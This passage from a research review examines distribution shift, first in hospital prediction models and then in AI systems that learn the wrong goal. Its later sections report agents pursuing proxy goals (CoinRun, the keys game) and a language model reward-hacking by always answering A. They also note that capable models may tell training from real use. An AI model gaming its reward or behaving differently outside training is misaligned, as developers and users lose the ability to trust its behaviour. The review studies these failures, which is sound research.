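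When Pike trained on the eICU hospitals instead, testing patterns did improve predictions, both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. The improvement in Boston remained when Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients, so it came from the variety of hospitals and not just from having more data. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set didn't make the testing patterns clearly useful elsewhere.

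This fits the earlier calculation for linear models, in which ordinary training on varied domains reduced the model's reliance on an unstable feature. Leaving out testing patterns may make sense when the data come from a single hospital, but it loses useful information when they come from many.

### Anchor regression in nine databases

Londschien and colleagues ran the largest hospital test of a method based on causal ideas. They used anchor regression, which penalizes prediction errors that differ systematically between domains, and a new version of it for boosted trees. The data covered 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

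Six databases were available for training, and each also served as a new domain for models trained on the other five. The researchers reserved three more for testing because they expected these to be especially different. One came from a Chinese children's hospital.

For creatinine, the boosted-tree version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the children's hospital. Because these gains sound small, Londschien and colleagues also estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For some databases, the anchor method roughly doubled that number. They describe their results as a rare success in a field where other methods designed for new domains have shown little benefit. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), for instance, set out to compare ordinary training with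 several such methods, including REx. Londschien and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of multi-hospital training among the mixed or negative results.

However, the reported gains are what the method can achieve with a well-chosen penalty. Without outcomes from the new hospital, the researchers chose the penalty by leaving out one training database at a time. This usually led to a mild penalty, which suited the ordinary adult databases but was too weak for the three unusual ones, where the method could help most.

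The models also kept all of their 100 to 200 features, including treatments and indicators of missing tests. The study therefore supports penalizing unstable relationships, but it doesn't test whether a model should use only causes.

### Using published effects as limits

*Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favor of causal knowledge. Before using any outcome data, its method sets limits on each feature's weight based on published medical studies. For example, smoking must increase the predicted risk of cardiovascular death by an amount within the published range. Local data then determine the exact weights within these limits, as well as the weights of newer measurements from CT scans.

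The constrained models were tested on data from 53,452 people in a lung-screening trial at 33 US hospitals. Models trained at one hospital and tested at the other 32 had an average AUROC of 0.656 without the constraints and 0.725 with them. Whichever hospital supplied the training data, the constrained models did better than all eight ordinary methods. They ranked patients about as well as unconstrained models trained on data from 32 hospitals.

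The limits also prevent errors like the one with asthma. Doctors give statins to people at high risk of heart disease, and serious illness lowers cholesterol, so high cholesterol can look harmless or even protective. In a second group of 6,814 adults, ordinary machine-learning models predicted that lowering cholesterol would raise the risk for 46% to 100% of participants. The constrained model predicted that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would reduce the risk of cardiovascular death by 13.5%, close to the 14% found in randomized trials.

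A model can perform better at other hospitals without being better protected against shift. The 33 hospitals took part in the same trial and averaged about 1,600 participants each, only a fraction of whom died of cardiovascular disease. An unconstrained model trained on so few deaths will have unreliable weights even for new patients at its own hospital. When Lai and colleagues trained on all 33 hospitals together, their method only matched the unconstrained ones. This suggests that the constraints mostly made up for a lack of data. That is useful to a small hospital, but it isn't the benefit that the minimax theorem describes.

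The method uses causal knowledge mainly to decide how much weight each feature should get, rather than to keep causes and drop everything else. It does exclude some features, such as events after the scan and indices that duplicate other measurements. It also gave a measure of the pulmonary artery zero weight in 89% of fits, because the measure's association with cardiovascular death was opposite to the published direction.

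### Several hospitals or local data?

A hospital that wants a prediction model has simpler alternatives, such as using a model trained on many other hospitals. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that a single model trained across the eICU hospitals transferred well to new ones, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data.

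This works less well when the outcome depends on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had done very well in a database from many institutions but did much worse at one site, where models developed locally with the same method and features did well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, nursing staff and local rules. How the outcome is determined therefore differs between hospitals, which violates a condition of the minimax theorem, and choosing causal features wouldn't help.

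Good results at one outside hospital also don't guarantee good results at the next. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that the more the groups differed, the less closely predicted risks matched observed risks.

The simplest use of local data is recalibration, which adjusts all the predicted risks together so that their average matches the local death rate. Only that rate has to be estimated. If 12% of patients die, a sample of 100 local patients estimates it with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 with an error of about 1 point. This adjustment can't change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it wouldn't correct for a misleading feature.

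Retraining can, but it needs more patients. Londschien and colleagues compared three options at each hospital: using the external model unchanged, refitting it on local patients, and training a new model on local patients alone. For refitting, they kept the structure of the boosted trees and updated only the predictions at the ends of the branches. The best option depended on the number of local patients:

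- With very few, the external model was best unchanged.
- With more, refitting was best.
- For most of the adult databases, a purely local model caught up with the unchanged external model at about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the task. Refitting must start to pay off no later than that.
- At about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, the external data no longer added anything.

The children's hospital needed data from only about 100 of its own patients to match the external model at predicting lactate or creatinine, because the external data came mostly from adults and were of little use there. A small general hospital could take years to collect enough cases.

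How well a model transfers also depends on its type. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with the Boston one and found that simple models, such as logistic regression, transferred more reliably than boosted trees or neural networks. It recommends complex models only for hospitals with a lot of local data. Pike's results suggest the opposite: logistic regression got worse at the new hospitals as the number of features grew, while boosted trees and random forests improved with the addition of trends.

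Cost is another obstacle to local training. Three Dutch hospitals already use locally trained models to judge when a patient can safely leave intensive care, but *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes setting up such models as slow and expensive, and hard for hospitals with little data.

Local retraining would not have solved the asthma problem, because the misleading pattern was in the hospitals' own records and more records from the same hospitals would have shown it too. Using the model would have caused the shift, since patients with asthma would have stopped getting the care that had kept them alive. Predicting what happens to a patient who is sent home means estimating the effect of a decision, which requires data on the treatment patients received, or an experiment.

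## What does the evidence say about AI systems that learn the wrong goal?

Besides relying on the wrong inputs, as a predictor can, a system that acts can competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a capability failure instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the goal developers or users set is an imperfect proxy for what they want.

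Some people connect this problem with causality. They argue that training may lead a system to rely on something that was only correlated with the intended goal. The system then fails in a new setting where the correlation no longer holds, so a robust system has to track what causes success. This is close to the argument for causal predictors, and it raises the same question of how often, and by how much, the correlation weakens in new settings.

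### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with it in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

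Getting the coin and going right earn the same reward in the training levels, so the reward gives no basis for learning one goal rather than the other. The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent had learned one proxy for the coin in its actions and another in its reward estimates.

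Agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins elsewhere too. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariance methods might also help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But those methods need training domains in which the correlation differs, and agents given even a few such levels mostly learned to go for the coin with ordinary training.

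Another of their games is harder to describe in terms of causes and correlates. The agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and testing had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Having a key is a cause of opening a chest, so an agent can go wrong by pursuing a true cause of its reward. Telling it to follow causes and ignore correlates wouldn't prevent this.

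### The brake light

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking turns on the light. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network learns to respond to pedestrians instead and drives well.

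An example with invented numbers shows how hard this mistake can be to detect. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 moments, then drives for 180 without braking, and the light is on whenever the driver braked one moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of braking and the first moment after braking ends, so it matches the driver's recorded actions 99% of the time. Once the rule controls the car, the light stays off and the car never brakes.

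De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. Some networks in that study also received the car's recent path. Lower perplexity means a better fit to the expert's recorded driving.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
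| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Here the extra information improved predictions on recordings but made the driving much worse. On the sixteen tabular tasks, extra features generally did no harm. An important difference is that a driving network's actions affect its next inputs, while a survey model's predictions don't change the next person's answers. Putting the network in control therefore causes a distribution shift, even on the same roads.

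As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Both methods need new experience, because recordings alone don't generally reveal which inputs the expert responded to. The problem also affects learning from people's preferences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which robots learned the wrong reward function in three tasks, even from large numbers of comparisons. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls causal confusion a common problem, and proposes using records of where people look to guide the network's attention.

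### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In CoinRun, levels that separated the two goals were either absent from training or made up at least 2% of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such levels are rarer. If the total reward in a level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, then an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. The paper proves that if training can end with any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce this agent, but not that it will. In two of the three maze games tested, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

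The proposed alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so an agent that ignores the true goal gets more of the levels where doing so hurts its performance. An agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best achievable result in any new mixture of the same levels. Like the theorem for causal predictors, this is a minimax guarantee over a stated class, but it guides the choice of training levels rather than features. Designers must also be able to produce levels where ignoring the true goal hurts performance, and reward the right behaviour in those levels. Existing methods only approximate the objective. They usually did better than ordinary training, but one did worse on the game with keys and chests because it estimated regret poorly.

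Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects with particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most of the agents trained on two goals, one after the other. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which of the two an agent would reach more often, and they were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Values learned from the first goal often persisted after training on the second.

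Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test, where agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line by 89% to 11%. Brown and Young can predict preferences well from an agent's training history in their own mazes, but this disagreement is a reason to doubt that such predictions carry over to other systems.

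The closest equivalent of CoinRun for language models is an experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). It used school maths problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions, and the right answer was always A in training. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. On 135 test questions with shuffled answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time.

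The models could still solve some of the maths questions they answered wrongly. According to a second language model that judged the answers, Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly but picked the wrong option on 66% of questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled answers. A stricter check of the final number in the reasoning put the figure at 19%. The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A about 84% of the time after further training on shuffled maths questions.

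Always choosing A takes no skill, so it is closer to a habit than to a goal like reaching the end of a level. The result is still relevant because the ability to solve the problem remained even though the final choice followed another rule. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy under the same training, but Llama's accuracy collapsed, so size alone does not prevent the failure.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a generalization failure into a small language model. They first trained the model to answer as one of two characters: "Alice", who answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions, which made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%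 on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labelled B. This shows that training can improve performance on one set of tasks and destroy it on another, even though the model is still able to do both. Because they trained the characters in on purpose, the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training creates them.

### Must a robust agent know what causes what?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a precise version of the idea that robustness requires causal knowledge. Their setting has environment variables linked by a causal graph, one decision, and a utility that depends on both. A local intervention changes a variable without taking the others into account, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. They assume that:

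- the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine utility, as when a model makes a prediction;
- the best decision rule is not the same for every possible distribution of the environment;
- the utility function is known;
- the agent makes near-optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe, when told which mixture applies.

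For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions are then enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent's expected utility is below the best possible by up to δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

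An invented example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal causes. An agent predicts whether a patient is ill and scores a point for being right. The risk of illness is 80% if somebody makes the patient smoke and 60% if somebody prevents smoking. Suppose somebody makes the patient smoke with probability q and otherwise makes the patient healthy. The overall risk is 0.8q, so an optimal agent with no other information switches from predicting "healthy" to "ill" when q passes 0.625. If the intervention prevents smoking instead, the agent switches at 0.833. An observer can calculate both risks from these two switching points and conclude that smoking affects the illness.

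The theorem does not imply that models should predict only from causes. In one of the paper's examples, the features are effects of the outcome, and the agent predicts the outcome from them. To do this well under every shift, it has to know how the effects arise and what has changed, but it can still use them.

The robustness condition is also extremely demanding. The all-features predictors in the sixteen tabular tasks each did well in one new domain, which is far too little to imply that they contain a causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities, such as handling new domains or new tasks, require different degrees of causal knowledge.

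### Why causal knowledge doesn't settle the goal

The observer in the smoking example had to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Suppose missing an ill patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. The agent then predicts "ill" whenever the risk exceeds one third. If somebody prevents smoking, the agent switches its prediction at q = 0.556, and an observer who thinks both mistakes are equally bad will infer a risk of 90% instead of 60%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises this as a general limitation. The causal result takes the agent's utility as given, but an agent may have learned a different goal that fitted the training environment equally well.

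Another theorem by Richens and Everitt supports the same conclusion. It shows that a complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. An agent could use a causal model of a CoinRun level to reach either the coin or the far wall, and a more accurate model would make it better at both. An agent that meets the robustness condition for the intended utility behaves as intended under all the shifts the condition covers, but the theorem about such agents assumes this behaviour and doesn't explain how training could produce it.

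### What do the tabular results add?

The causal argument assumes that relying on a correlate will usually fail in a new setting. The results on the sixteen tabular tasks weaken this assumption, because the correlations that the all-features models relied on usually stayed useful in another region or group of patients.

But the survey models used correlates as evidence about a fixed target, and learning the wrong goal is a different kind of mistake. Two CoinRun agents can behave identically in training but have different goals. One uses position as evidence, heading right because coins are usually there, and stops if it sees a coin on the way. The other runs past the coin because its goal is the position itself. A survey model can't make this mistake, because its output is always a prediction of the recorded outcome.

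The training data also differ. No survey feature predicts income perfectly, so ordinary training favors combining several. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could reach it without learning anything about coins.

The tabular tests also provide little information about rare failures. If a model fails disastrously in one case in 1,000, a test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and one more error would hardly change the accuracy. An adversary or a system that searches for ways to score highly can look for these cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the intended objective. The tests also did not include large, deliberate changes such as a reversed correlation, or models whose actions affect their later inputs, like the driving network.

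Finally, Nastl and Hardt worked with named survey columns, such as "marital status", that they could remove to measure the effect. A large neural network learns features that nobody has named, so researchers can't sort them into causes and effects as easily. Good results from models that use every survey column are therefore weak evidence about how such a network will behave with the features it learns.

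### Causal features inside a language model

Researchers can sometimes find features inside a network by experiment. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B to predict whether its answers would be correct. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. They first located the internal features that carry these comparisons. Then, in a method they call counterfactual simulation, they copied those features from each new prompt into the model's processing of other prompts that it was known to answer correctly, and checked whether its answers changed as they should.

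The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones on the price task, before and after replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The second method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

| Method | Original prompts | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier on internal state | 0.955 | 0.627 |
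| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The classifier did better on familiar prompts, but the causal method did far better on altered ones, as proponents of causal prediction would expect. Across ten such tests, counterfactual simulation came first in eight and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the causal method. The researchers could intervene in the network, so they did not have to guess which features affected its answers. They also changed only parts of the prompt that were irrelevant to the task, so the right way to solve it stayed the same. On familiar prompts with exam questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew little about how the model reaches its answers, the causal method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

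The study measured correctness rather than goals. Its method checks whether the model still uses the mechanism behind its earlier correct answers. The CoinRun agent failed because it kept using its old mechanism, so a similar check would help there only if researchers had already discovered that the mechanism was "go right".

### Next-token training on causal data

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) tested whether this teaches them to rely on causes. The test used an artificial world of 64 variables linked by a fixed causal graph. Each training text lists some of the variables with their values. A variable's causes determine its value, but the sign sometimes flips at random. The aim is to recover the value without the flip, but the training texts include the flips.

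A simplified case shows the difficulty. Suppose a variable's causes imply a value of 1 or −1, the sign flips 25% of the time, and one of the variable's effects reveals whether it flipped. The expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | Error on recorded value | Error on unflipped value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the causes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Also uses the effect | 0 | 1 |

Arpit proves in general that access to effects never raises the best predictor's training error and never lowers its error on the unflipped value. Using the effect therefore helps someone who wants to predict the recorded outcome, as in the survey tasks, and harms only someone who regards the flips as errors. This is closer to goal misspecification, since a system trained on people's judgements can likewise learn to reproduce their errors.

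Models trained on texts that listed causes before their effects never saw an effect before the variable they had to predict. When one appeared there in testing, they still used it and did badly. Wider models and more data helped much more with irrelevant variables than with effects. Arpit's remedy adds a copy of each text with the effects moved earlier, and trains the model to give the same prediction for both versions.

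Arpit also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, using a simpler version of the method that adds irrelevant facts and wrong hints to the training questions. On test questions with twelve kinds of added text, average accuracy was 70.6% with this method and 60.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On unaltered questions, the figures were 73.0% and 74.0% respectively. The gain is large, but someone had to decide in advance which kinds of text the model should ignore, and every hint was wrong by design. The experiment is good evidence about resisting misleading text but has little bearing on goals, since both models had the same task.

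### How worried should people be?

The best argument for concern is that a system can pass every test that resembles its training and still have the wrong goal. If two goals earn the same reward, more training of the same kind can't correct a system that has learned the wrong one, and a more capable system will pursue that goal more effectively. Barzdukas and colleagues expect more capable models to notice the differences between training tasks and real use more easily, which would give behaviour that depends on those differences a better chance of surviving training. Even a wrong goal that rarely affects behaviour can be dangerous if a capable system can do great damage on those rare occasions.

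However, researchers produced nearly all of these failures on purpose, by making a correlation perfect or almost perfect. Breaking the correlation in 1 to 10% of levels prevented most of them. Real training data are usually far more varied than a game with the coin always in the same place, so such failures may be less common in practice. The tabular results support this, because nobody designed those correlations to hold or fail, and they mostly held well enough. Some of the larger language models also avoided the failure despite a perfect correlation.

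The evidence that capable systems can learn the wrong goal is convincing, but we can't use these experiments to estimate how often ordinary training produces one. For that, we would need to test systems trained for real use, in situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing its likely proxies would lead to different actions. *Alignment via Generalization* similarly proposes describing the intended behaviour with many imperfect measures and keeping some of them out of training as tests.
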